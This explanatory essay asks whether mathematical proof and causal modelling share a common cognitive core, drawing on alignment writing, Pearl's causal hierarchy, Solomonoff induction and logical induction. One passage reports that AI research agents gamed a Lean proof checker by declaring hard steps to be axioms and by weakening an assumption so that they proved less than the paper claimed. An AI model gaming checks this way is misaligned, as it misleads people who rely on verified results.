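# Do Mathematical Proof and Causal Reasoning Share a Common Core? Correlated Coverage in General Intelligence

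## What correlated coverage means

Correlated coverage is a term from AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people want. A domain of problems has correlated coverage if an agent that handles many of them well will probably handle the rest well too. The usual example is the human species. Humans have landed probes on Mars and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Landing a probe takes causal modelling, which means finding out what causes what and using that to predict the effects of actions and what would have happened under different conditions. Proving the theorem takes a very long chain of valid deductions. Natural selection favoured neither achievement in our ancestors, and no other animal has managed either. Why did both abilities appear in the same species,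 and would they also appear together in a machine?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, defined the term in *Correlated coverage*, a page on the alignment reference site Arbital. A domain has correlated coverage if an advanced agent that handles some large number of the domain's problems "the way we want" is likely to handle all of them that way. He deliberately avoids the words "competent" and "correct", presumably so that the definition also fits matters of value, where people dispute whether correct answers exist.

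One can write the idea as a conditional probability. For a domain D, the quantity

P(the agent handles a new problem in D well, given that it has handled n others in D well)

is high. The difficulty lies in where the new problem comes from. A pupil who gets 1,000 multiplication questions right will very likely get the next one right, and ordinary statistics explains why: all the questions come out of the same barrel. Correlated coverage is a stronger property. The probability has to stay high when the later problems differ in kind from the earlier ones.

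Yudkowsky's *Advanced agent properties*, on Arbital, lists typical properties of advanced agents, such as the ability to learn domains that weren't built in, but gives no necessary and sufficient conditions. A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Correlated coverage is a claim about advanced agents, so a bee's failure at dams is not a counterexample. The claim is partly circular, though, because if an agent counts as advanced partly for its ability to learn new domains, some of its wide coverage follows from the label alone. It is an empirical question whether real systems that do well at many problems are agents of this sort.

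Yudkowsky's example of a domain with correlated coverage is questions of fact. Human brains evolved to work out which plants were poisonous and which rivals were plotting, and the same kind of brain later produced General Relativity. He explains this by a shared core, meaning a common mechanism or principle behind competence in several domains. His candidate is Bayesian updating (revising beliefs by the rules of probability as evidence comes in) combined with a preference for simple hypotheses. He counts a factual question as covered if people could build a superintelligence to answer it, and he grants that people first had to discover and adopt the cultural rules of science. Coverage in this sense requires only the capacity to reach an answer eventually, even with a great deal of help, which is much weaker than answering the 1,001st question as well as the first thousand.

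Human preferences are his example of a domain that lacks the property. An AI could decide 1,000 issues the way people want and still get the 1,001st wrong. The first 1,000 might determine 12 of the ways values can vary, while the 1,001st depends on a thirteenth.

Strictly, the definition concerns a single domain. Applying it to proof and causal modelling means asking whether they belong to one domain in this sense, so that handling problems well in one makes handling them well in the other likely. This might hold in only one direction, with skill at causal modelling making skill at proof likely but not the reverse.

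### Deep commonalities

The pairing of Mars probes with Fermat's Last Theorem comes from a companion Arbital page, *general intelligence*, which also gives the argument for expecting proof and causal modelling to belong together. Humans outperform chimpanzees at an enormous range of tasks, and evolution did not prepare humans for most of these tasks individually. If the tasks had nothing in common, we would have no reason to expect one species to be better at all of them. *General intelligence* concludes that the tasks must have "deep commonalities", meaning that they break down into many of the same cognitive subproblems, and that human brains are better at these subproblems.

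An ancient Greek would have had trouble seeing what a ship's captain and a smith have in common, since little that one learns seems useful to the other. Someone who has heard of the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum can guess. Both trades involve plans made of smaller, practised chunks of action, which one hypothesis says the cortex handles. Both also involve correcting movements in real time, which may be the work of the cerebellum. The page describes this as a deliberately crude sketch and says the real list of differences between humans and chimpanzees is far longer.

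The next step in the argument is more contentious. Nobody at the time knew how to build a mind with human range, so some of what tasks have in common had to be still undiscovered. Learning about the cortex and cerebellum had made different trades look more alike, and learning more would presumably do the same. Someone who can predict which way their opinion will move should move it now, so people should already believe that tasks have more in common than they can currently see.

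This works only if all the discoveries support the same conclusion, and some do not. Neuroscientists have also found that formal reasoning and intuitive physics use different brain networks. Someone who learned this would think the two had less in common. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) takes this body of work as its starting point.

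The Arbital argument also leaves open where the commonalities lie. They may lie in the problems themselves, so that any mind would have to deal with them, or only in how humans approach the problems. In the second case, engineers could build a machine that proves theorems by some other route but cannot predict what happens when someone closes a valve.

### Between blue cars and tic-tac-toe

Two abilities can be closer together or further apart, and the same Arbital page illustrates this range with two positions that nobody holds.

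An AI that can drive blue cars could also drive red cars, because driving takes the same work whatever the paint. No red car ever meets exactly the situations that a blue car meets, but to drive any blue car reliably, a system must cope with roads and surfaces that its designers could not list in advance, and red cars meet that same range. To make an AI that drives only blue cars, the designers would have to add something that stops it from driving red ones. If that part broke, the AI would be able to drive red cars too.

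A program doesn't need a mind general enough to do anything a human can in order to play tic-tac-toe, because a short program can search every possible game to its end. Programs have even reached superhuman play at Go, a vastly harder board game, without general AI, contrary to some serious predictions.

Proof and causal modelling fall somewhere between these extremes, and people dispute where. The Arbital page frames the question as the distance from a natural design for an agent that can do X to an agent that can do Y. Estimates of that distance depend on beliefs about how far interesting problems break down into the same subproblems, and about whether a general method is a more natural way to attack a given problem than an algorithm made specially for it. People disagree about both. Problems can share a subproblem even if some of them can be solved without a general method. Chess and diplomacy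 both require looking ahead to an opponent's replies, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with special-purpose methods that were no use for diplomacy. Special-purpose methods could in principle also work for proof without helping with causal modelling.

A related disagreement is whether general intelligence is one widely applicable method (the compact hypothesis) or many narrow methods joined together (the ensemble hypothesis). *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, sketches an ensemble mind that selects or generates narrow problem-solvers for each task and then combines their results. Such a mind could still have correlated coverage if it selected problem-solvers and combined their results as well for causal reasoning as for mathematical proof.

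Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares discuss generality again in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk. They contrast Deep Blue, which could not even play checkers, with AlphaGo, the program that conquered Go. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm went on to break records in chess, and the approach also did well at Atari video games. They don't mention that DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, trained a fresh network for each board game, so the learning method carried over from Go to chess, but a network trained on Go still could not play chess.

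Yudkowsky and Soares explain what more general learning might be like with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises separate routes to the hardware store and the grocery store, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, plan around rush-hour traffic and perhaps lay out the streets of another town. A shared core for proof and causal modelling would be something like a map that serves for both. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, so we can't calculate whether such a core exists and have to rely on evidence.

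### Some terms from machine learning

Much of that evidence concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units or "neurons", that learns from examples to continue a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of building one. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons (the "weights") to reduce its errors. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate given answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts and developers reward the good ones. When a program can verify the answers, as with many mathematics and coding problems, this is called reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with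 a scoring rule, and benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

### Shared scores, shared machinery and transfer

The claim that proof and causal modelling "go together" can mean three things. The weakest is shared scores, which means that systems better at one tend to be better at the other. Shared machinery means that systems use the same internal processes for both. Transfer means that a system that learns one gets better at the other without training on it.

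An invented example shows that each can hold alone. Three companies each build two AI models. Every model takes a proof exam and a causal exam, each worth 100 marks. The causal exam asks what would happen if someone closed particular valves in a network of pipes.

Suppose Company A builds two models, each with two separate networks, one for proofs and one for problems about pipes. It spends ten times as much on one model as on the other. The more expensive model does better on both exams, even though its two networks never exchange signals.

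Company B sends every problem through one common component that keeps track of intermediate steps. The company trains one model mostly on theorems and the other mostly on pipes, so each is strong where the other is weak. The common component already works as well as it ever will, and further training on proofs only teaches a model more theorems.

Company C also uses separate networks and pairs a strong one with a weak one in each model. Its models take both exams within one time limit, starting with proofs. Practice at proofs makes the proof network faster, which leaves more time for the pipe exam.

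| Company | Marks of its two models (proof/causal) | Causal mark after engineers switch off the parts that do proofs | Causal mark after more proof training | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40/35 and 85/80 | Stays the same | Stays the same | Shared scores only |
| B | 85/40 and 40/85 | Collapses | Stays the same | Shared machinery only |
| C | 85/40 and 40/85 | Does not fall | Rises | Transfer only |

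Company C's gain meets the definition of transfer, but it is a rather disappointing kind. A careful experimenter would give each exam a separate time limit.

Researchers look for shared scores by testing many people or systems on both abilities and correlating the results. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, cites a correlation of 0.72 between people's verbal and mathematical test scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. He compares it with the 0.76 correlation between grip strength in people's dominant and other hands. Two hands have separate muscles, but body size and general health can make both strong, much as Company A's budget improved both of its networks. For AI models, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.82. But later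 models are better at nearly everything, and developers train on much the same internet text. Krakauer points out that either fact could produce such a pattern without a common reasoning mechanism.

Evidence on shared machinery has to come from inside the system. In people, it comes from brain scans and the effects of brain injuries. In language models, researchers can disrupt chosen neurons and see which abilities suffer. Han and colleagues did this with six models and 46 tasks, after estimating which 0.1 per cent of neurons mattered most for each task. The overlap between two tasks averaged 12.9 per cent within the same domain, such as formal or physical reasoning, and 3.0 per cent across domains. Disrupting the neurons behind one formal task cut accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0 per cent and on tasks outside the domain by 3.0 per cent.

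These numbers are evidence against a large common mechanism, though less direct than they could be. The formal tasks covered arithmetic, logic and reading code, but not writing proofs. Physical reasoning, such as judging whether a surface reflects or absorbs sunlight, is only part of causal modelling. The analysis also left out the attention mechanism, which these models use to pass information from one word to another, so it could have missed common machinery there.

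The cleanest evidence for transfer comes from an experiment in which researchers train one group on proofs, give a comparable group some other training, and test both on causal problems that neither has practised. People's sense of which tasks are alike is a poor guide to what such experiments will find in machines. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent with digits, 36.4 per cent in English, 17.9 per cent in Spanish and 6.8 per cent in Italian. To a person who knows the language, "2 + 5" and "two plus five" are nearly the same problem. These were small models that had only been pretrained, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

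De Varda and colleagues located the 1 per cent of units that mattered most when each model did sums written in digits. Models that used more of these units for sums written in English also got more of those sums right, with a correlation of 0.75. A model almost always got a sum in words wrong when it didn't use these units, and it did better but could still fail when it did.

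## What proof and causal modelling each demand

Appearances are a poor guide to how much two tasks share, so this section describes exactly what proof and causal modelling each involve. Proof is simpler to define.

### Proof in a formal system

A formal system has a language of formulas, some axioms (formulas one may write down without argument) and rules for getting new formulas from old ones. A derivation, or formal proof, is a list of formulas, ending with the theorem, in which every formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

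Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, use a very small system of this kind. The arrow → means "if … then". There are three axioms and one rule, modus ponens, which takes X and X → Y and gives Y. Two of the axioms are enough to prove that any statement implies itself:

- Axiom 1: A → (B → A)
- Axiom 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

The letters are blanks that take any formula. The proof of A → A has five lines:

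1. (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)), from Axiom 2 with A → A for B and A for C
2. A → ((A → A) → A), from Axiom 1 with A → A for B
3. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A), by modus ponens from lines 2 and 1
4. A → (A → A), from Axiom 1 with A for B
5. A → A, by modus ponens from lines 4 and 3

The theorem is obvious, but its proof depends on substituting A → A for B, which is hard to think of. Checking the proof takes no such insight. A checker compares lines 1, 2 and 4 with the axioms and confirms that lines 3 and 5 follow from the lines they cite. The work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof.

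Finding a proof can require a very large search. At each step, Ota and colleagues' program can write down one of the three axioms or apply modus ponens, and it fills in the blanks automatically. These four options give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of five steps and about 10³⁰ of fifty steps. A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need some 40 trillion years to try all the fifty-step ones. Many sequences break the rules, and a good prover never tries most of the others, but the total still multiplies with every extra step. Every valid formula of this logic has a proof in the system, but the proof may be long or hard to find.

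In a March 1956 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann how fast the work of deciding whether a formula has a proof of length n must grow as n grows. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could do all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, says one can see the letter as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. This problem, which is still open, asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

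### What mathematicians do besides proving

Most provable statements are not worth proving. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, show this with a deliberately silly example. If you join ten true statements in pairs with "and", then join the results in pairs, and so on, you get roughly 100 statements, then 10,000, then 100 million, all of them true and none of any interest. Human mathematics is a tiny part of what the axioms imply, and provability alone doesn't distinguish it from the rest. Mathematicians also choose definitions, guess which statements are true before they can prove them, and judge which ones matter. Barkeshli and colleagues include all of this in their criteria for an AI system that discovers mathematics on its own.

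Proof also requires checking that the formal statement is the one somebody meant. *CausalSmith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes an automated research system built around Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and reports two ways its AI agents got past the checker. In one run, an agent declared the hard steps to be axioms. In another, an agent altered an assumption and so proved a weaker theorem than the accompanying paper claimed. Lean can list the axioms behind a proof on request, which exposes the first problem. It cannot detect the altered assumption, because the proof of the weaker theorem is valid, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

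### Causal models and Pearl's three levels

The standard mathematical object for causal reasoning is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It consists of a set of variables, an equation for how each one comes from its causes and from chance, and probabilities for the chance factors. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, gives a simple example with three variables, leaving the probabilities out:

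A = u₁, B = A + u₂, C = 2B

Here u₁ and u₂ are outside factors. If u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, then A = 1, B = 3 and C = 6. Now suppose someone sets B to 7, an intervention Pearl writes as do(B=7). This replaces the equation for B with B = 7 and leaves the other equations alone, so A is still 1 and C becomes 14. If someone only observes that B is 7, the equation for B still holds, so u₁ and u₂ must add up to 7, and the observation is evidence about A.

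Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association is about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. His example in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention is about what happens if we act, such as whether a headache will go away if I take an aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after I took an aspirin would have gone away without it. To answer this, we infer the outside factors from what actually happened, then change the equation for taking aspirin and run the model again.

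### One set of data, two causal models

Let X be whether a person takes a vitamin pill and Y whether they get through the winter without a cold, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of the people take the pill, so P(X=1) = 0.5. Of those who take it, 80 per cent stay well, so P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8. Of the rest, 20 per cent stay well, so P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.2. Among 1,000 people the records look like this:

| | Stayed well | Caught a cold |
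|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 400 | 100 |
| Did not take it | 100 | 400 |

In the first causal model, whether someone takes the pill is random, and taking it raises their chance of staying well from 20 to 80 per cent. If a health service gave it to everyone, 80 per cent would stay well, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.8.

In the second, the pill does nothing. Half of the people have a cautious temperament, but nobody recorded who they are. The cautious people all take the pill and wash their hands a lot, and 80 per cent of them stay well. The others never take it, and 20 per cent stay well. Giving everyone the pill changes nobody's temperament, so P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

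Both models produce exactly the same table, so records on another million people would make its proportions more precise but would not show which model is right. A randomised trial would show this. Suppose the health service gave the pill to 100 people chosen by lot. About 80 would stay well if the first model is right, and about 50 if the second is. Chance would typically change either figure by only four or five people, so one winter would be enough to tell these two models apart.

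Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. For almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the level above unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions, so for any causal model, there is another that matches it on every observation but differs on the effect of some action. Where the variables depend on each other, the proof constructs this second model much as in the pill example, by letting a single hidden factor drive all the variables.

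Experiments also leave some causal questions unanswered. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment for which every trial finds 50 per cent survival, with or without it. The treatment may do nothing, or half of the patients may survive only if they get it and the other half only if they don't. A patient who got the treatment and died would have died anyway on the first account, but was killed by the treatment on the second. No trial that compares the survival rates of treated and untreated patients can show which account is true.

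The theorem still allows conclusions about causes, but they require an experiment or an assumption in addition to observations. As *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains, researchers often assume that the true model belongs to some restricted class, which may rule out the rival models. In the pill example, it would be enough to know that no hidden factor affects both pills and colds.

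### Calculating in a model and finding one

Calculating inside a given causal model is mathematics. Once either pill model is fully specified, the answer of 0.8 or 0.5 follows by arithmetic, as surely as A → A follows from the axioms. Tan and Syrgkanis's research system is built on a Lean library of 8,179 machine-checked definitions and theorems about causal inference. The library covers Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observations.

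Finding the right model uses a lot of mathematics, but someone also has to think of caution as a possible hidden cause, decide what to measure and run the trial. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) includes a proof, in about nine hundred lines of Lean, that certain observations determine the effect of an intervention. The proof assumes, among other things, that no hidden influence affects both the variable to be changed and the outcome. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but whether a real climate or patient meets them is an empirical question.

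The distinction matters for tests of causal reasoning because many of them give the whole causal model in the question. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on questions of this type, each with a full description of ten yes-or-no variables. When the model is given, Pearl's levels no longer differ in the knowledge they require. Association even becomes harder than intervention, reversing the usual order, because reasoning back from an observed value to its causes generally takes more calculation than fixing a value and working forwards. Such questions can be very hard, and exact calculation is intractable in the worst cases, but a system could answer all of them correctly and still be very bad at finding out why people catch colds.

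Real tasks usually mix proof and causal modelling. The text of a self-contained computer program states exactly how each value comes from others, so a programmer could in principle find any bug by deduction. In practice, programmers usually guess which line is to blame, change it and run the program again, which is an intervention. They experiment even though the text is a complete model, because no real reasoner works out everything that follows from what it knows. If the fault lies in a failing disk or another company's server, the text is not a complete model, and the programmer can't find the fault by deduction from the text alone.

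Newton's mechanics separates the two more clearly. Given the law of gravity and the positions and speeds of the planets, we can calculate their future paths, and also what would happen if the Moon disappeared. In the 1840s, Uranus was off its calculated path. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury was also slightly off its calculated path, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, but none existed. Newton's law was slightly wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. Le Verrier's calculations were sound both times, but they could not show whether to add a planet or replace the law.

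Diagnosis combines causal reasoning with arithmetic. If a doctor knows how common each disease is and how often each one causes a rash, the probability of each disease given a rash follows from the rules of probability. But the doctor can't work out from those rules whether the list of diseases is complete or whether the patient's medicine caused the rash. To check the medicine, the doctor may have to stop it and see whether the rash clears.

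Choosing a treatment from past records is riskier still. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a clinic that gives one treatment to the oldest fifth of its patients and another to everyone else. With one choice of numbers, nobody on the first treatment recovers and 37.5 per cent of those on the second do. Yet the first treatment would cure 40 per cent of patients if everyone got it, against 30 per cent for the second. It looks useless only because the oldest patients don't recover on either. Someone who has the equations can work this out in a few lines of algebra, but even a brilliant mathematician might recommend the wrong treatment if the records omit the patients' ages.

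### Common ground

Proof and causal modelling both involve supposing something and working out what follows. To prove "if A, then X", a mathematician supposes A and derives X. A may be unproved. For example, mathematicians have derived many theorems from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, without knowing whether it is true. Someone who asks about do(B=7) likewise supposes that B is set to 7 and works out what follows.

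The two kinds of supposing follow different rules, however. A proof adds the supposition to the existing premises and keeps them all. In Makhija's example, with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 2, the equations already imply that B is 3, so adding B = 7 produces a contradiction, from which anything follows in standard logic. An intervention that sets B to 7 avoids the contradiction by deleting the equation that made B equal 3. A good mathematician could learn this deletion rule in minutes, since Makhija states it as mathematics and proves theorems about it. Knowing which equation a real action would delete takes knowledge of the world, such as whether a pill replaces one cause of good health or also leads people to stop washing their hands.

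Both abilities also depend on good abstractions. A mathematician proves a lemma once and then uses it as a single step. Ota and colleagues' program started from the axioms with no human mathematics, found tens of thousands of theorems and turned some of them into new steps for later proofs, favouring general theorems that it had trouble proving again. A causal modeller has to choose variables, and a poor choice can leave a question without a single answer. For example, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up. Even good variables do not remove the need for causal assumptions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the causal hierarchy theorem to models that group detailed variables into coarser ones.

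Proof and causal modelling also both require search. *Boule or Baguette* (2026) describes proving as a search through a graph whose points are sets of statements and whose arrows are rules of inference. The number of possible causal models also grows very quickly as variables are added. There are 25 ways to draw cause-and-effect arrows among three variables without making a loop, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ among ten.

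These similarities are real but rather general. Chess also requires supposition and search, and Deep Blue managed both without being able to prove theorems or find causes. A useful shared core would have to include something more specific that works in both domains, such as a way to tell which of a vast number of options deserve attention.

### Certainty, premises and checking

A correct proof stays correct whatever anyone discovers later, whereas a causal conclusion rests on evidence, which comes in degrees. In the pill example, a person who gets the pill by lot is only 1.6 times as likely to stay well under the first model as under the second (0.8 against 0.5). It takes results from many such people to settle which model is right, and a later study could reopen the question.

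Proof and causal modelling also treat their premises differently. A proof takes its premises as fixed, so the curvature of real space is no objection to a theorem of Euclidean geometry. A causal modeller is trying to discover the premises. Mathematicians do sometimes change their axioms and definitions, and this work is closer to causal modelling than proving is, because they judge the new premises by how fruitful they are. But observation does not refute those premises in the way it refuted Le Verrier's prediction of a second planet.

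The practical difference between proof and causal modelling is in how claims are checked. A computer can check a formal proof line by line without knowing what the theorem is about, which also makes proofs convenient for training AI systems with automatic rewards. Checking a causal claim may take a trial with hundreds of patients. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, explain that, in principle, random sampling can test claims about association and randomised trials can test claims about intervention. Experiments can also test some counterfactual claims. For example, researchers can record which treatment each patient would have chosen before assigning one at random, and so learn how those who would have refused a drug do when they get it. But no experiment can directly measure how many patients would live with a drug and die without it,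 because nobody can both take it and not take it.

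## Candidates for a common core

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes that the shared core is Bayesian updating with a preference for simple hypotheses. This method has an exact mathematical form, so one can work out what it covers.

### Bayes' rule and short programs

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence, and P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. The odds between two hypotheses after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of their values of P(E|H). In the pill example, each person who is randomly assigned the pill and stays well multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 1.6.

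The rule needs a prior to start from. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior that would serve for any subject. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s, and treat every computer program that could print such a string as a hypothesis. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ(p), which is the chance of producing that exact program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of a string x, in the form that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives, is the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with x:

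M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Suppose the observations so far are 01010101 and only two programs fit them. A 5-bit program prints 01 for ever, and a 12-bit program prints 01 four times and then only 1s. (Real programs are longer, and infinitely many would fit.) The weights are 1/32 and 1/4,096, so the odds are 128 to 1 in favour of the short program, and the next bit is 0 with probability 128/129, or about 99.2 per cent. If the next bit is 1, it rules out the short program immediately. When hypotheses give only probabilities, evidence against the shorter one reduces its odds gradually. If the longer hypothesis makes each new observation twice as probable as the shorter one does, the odds are even after seven observations, because 2⁷ = 128.

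This procedure looks like a core because nothing in it is specific to plants or planets. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows how to turn other kinds of learning into the prediction of a sequence. For medical diagnosis, for example, the sequence lists one patient's symptoms, then the diagnosis, then the next patient's symptoms, and the task is to predict the next diagnosis. If a program with prior weight w generates the sequence, the probabilities that the method gives to wrong next symbols add up to at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence runs. For a 12-bit program, that total is about 8.3. This is a very pure form of correlated coverage, since the bound holds even when later stretches of the sequence look quite unlike earlier ones, as long as one program produces them all.

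No real machine can fully have this property, however. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which the predictor gives every next bit a probability of at most one half. A computer can produce this sequence by running the predictor, yet the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's method escapes this argument only because no computer can carry it out exactly. Computers can run approximations, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that different approximations do not always converge, so two machines that approximate the same method could keep making different predictions.

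It is also unclear how much the preference for simplicity helps. Program length depends on the programming language. If a translator from one language to another takes 1,000 bits, a program's length can change by about that much, so a seven-bit difference in length may mean nothing. Sterkenburg argues that the method learns every computable pattern because it gives each one some weight, and that any other set of positive weights would eventually learn them too. The weights affect how many mistakes the method makes before then, but favouring short programs reduces mistakes only if the world's patterns are short in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the world.

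### From predicting to acting

A perfect predictor can still be wrong about what its own actions will do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A system that watches the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. If the system then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, and treats its own choice as one more observation, it will expect the prize with probability 1 whichever box it picks, when the correct probability is 1/2.

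To get 1/2, the system has to treat its choice as an intervention, which cuts the link between the prize's location and the choice. It can do this only if it knows that the location came first. If opening a box made the prize appear there, the records of the expert's choices would look the same, and the prediction of 1 would be right.

The two pill models raise the same problem. They fit every record equally well, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them, and a preference for simplicity would keep favouring the shorter model.

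One remedy is to let the system experiment. Hutter's (2003) *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* combines Solomonoff's prior with decision theory to define AIXI, an idealised agent. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward. Because its actions are inputs to these programs, AIXI never treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize was. It can learn the effects of its actions by trying them. So the Bayesian candidate can cover a good deal of causal modelling, but only if action is added to updating and simplicity.

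### Uncertainty about theorems

The problem is more serious for mathematical proof. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* includes a table comparing induction with deduction. It pairs Bayes' rule with modus ponens, the prior with a theory's axioms, and universal induction with a universal theorem prover. These are two parallel schemes, each with its own rule of inference, rather than a single scheme that does both induction and deduction.

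*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why Bayes' rule can't also do the theorem prover's job. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, since in standard logic any statement implies a true one. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating any digits of π. By the same reasoning, it must give probability 1 to every theorem, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

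Working mathematicians can learn from a proof. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. An ideal Bayesian would have learned nothing from Zhang's proof, because it would already have been certain of the result. Bayes' rule is for responding to new evidence, which a proof doesn't contain, and the rule doesn't help mathematicians find proofs.

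Garrabrant and colleagues propose a repair called logical induction. In their model, a market offers a share in every mathematical statement, which pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. A slow, separate process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

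Traders can correct prices without understanding the statements. Suppose φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 50. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and one of them must pay a dollar. To avoid losing money to this trader forever, the reasoner has to learn to make the two prices add up to a dollar. Other traders look for subtler patterns. If nobody has a quick way to predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. If a pattern of theorems is easy to write down, their prices approach a dollar, often long before the slow process produces the proofs.

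Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets this standard. Each day it adds more trading strategies to a mixture, with smaller weights for later ones, and searches for prices at which the whole mixture can make almost no profit. The resemblance to Solomonoff's weighted programs is deliberate. The shares could also be about pixels in a webcam image, or about pixels and arithmetic together, so one market could learn about the world and about theorems by the same procedure. This is the best formal reason to think that a single principle could cover both.

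Yet the principle covers only what to believe, not how to find things, so the proofs still come from the separate process. Nobody can direct the algorithm to work on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because it has no method for choosing what to work on next. It is also hopelessly slow, and not just because of bad engineering. No computer can work out in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of each theorem. That calculation would provide a general method for deciding which statements of arithmetic have proofs, and logicians have shown that no such method exists.

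Science has the same gap. The hard part of explaining Mercury's path was thinking of general relativity. An ideal Bayesian starts with every theory on its list, so it never has to think of one. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm finds its "theories" by brute force, going through all the efficient ways of detecting a pattern.

### Search guided by learned judgement

If both abilities depend on finding good ideas among many bad ones, the core might be a method of search. One universal method is Leonid Levin's "universal optimal search", which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists among the ideas closely related to Solomonoff's. It runs all programs in parallel, gives more time to shorter ones and checks their outputs. If some program of ℓ bits can solve a problem in t steps, Levin's method will solve it in roughly t × 2^ℓ steps. It works for any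 problem whose solutions a computer can check, including finding formal proofs.

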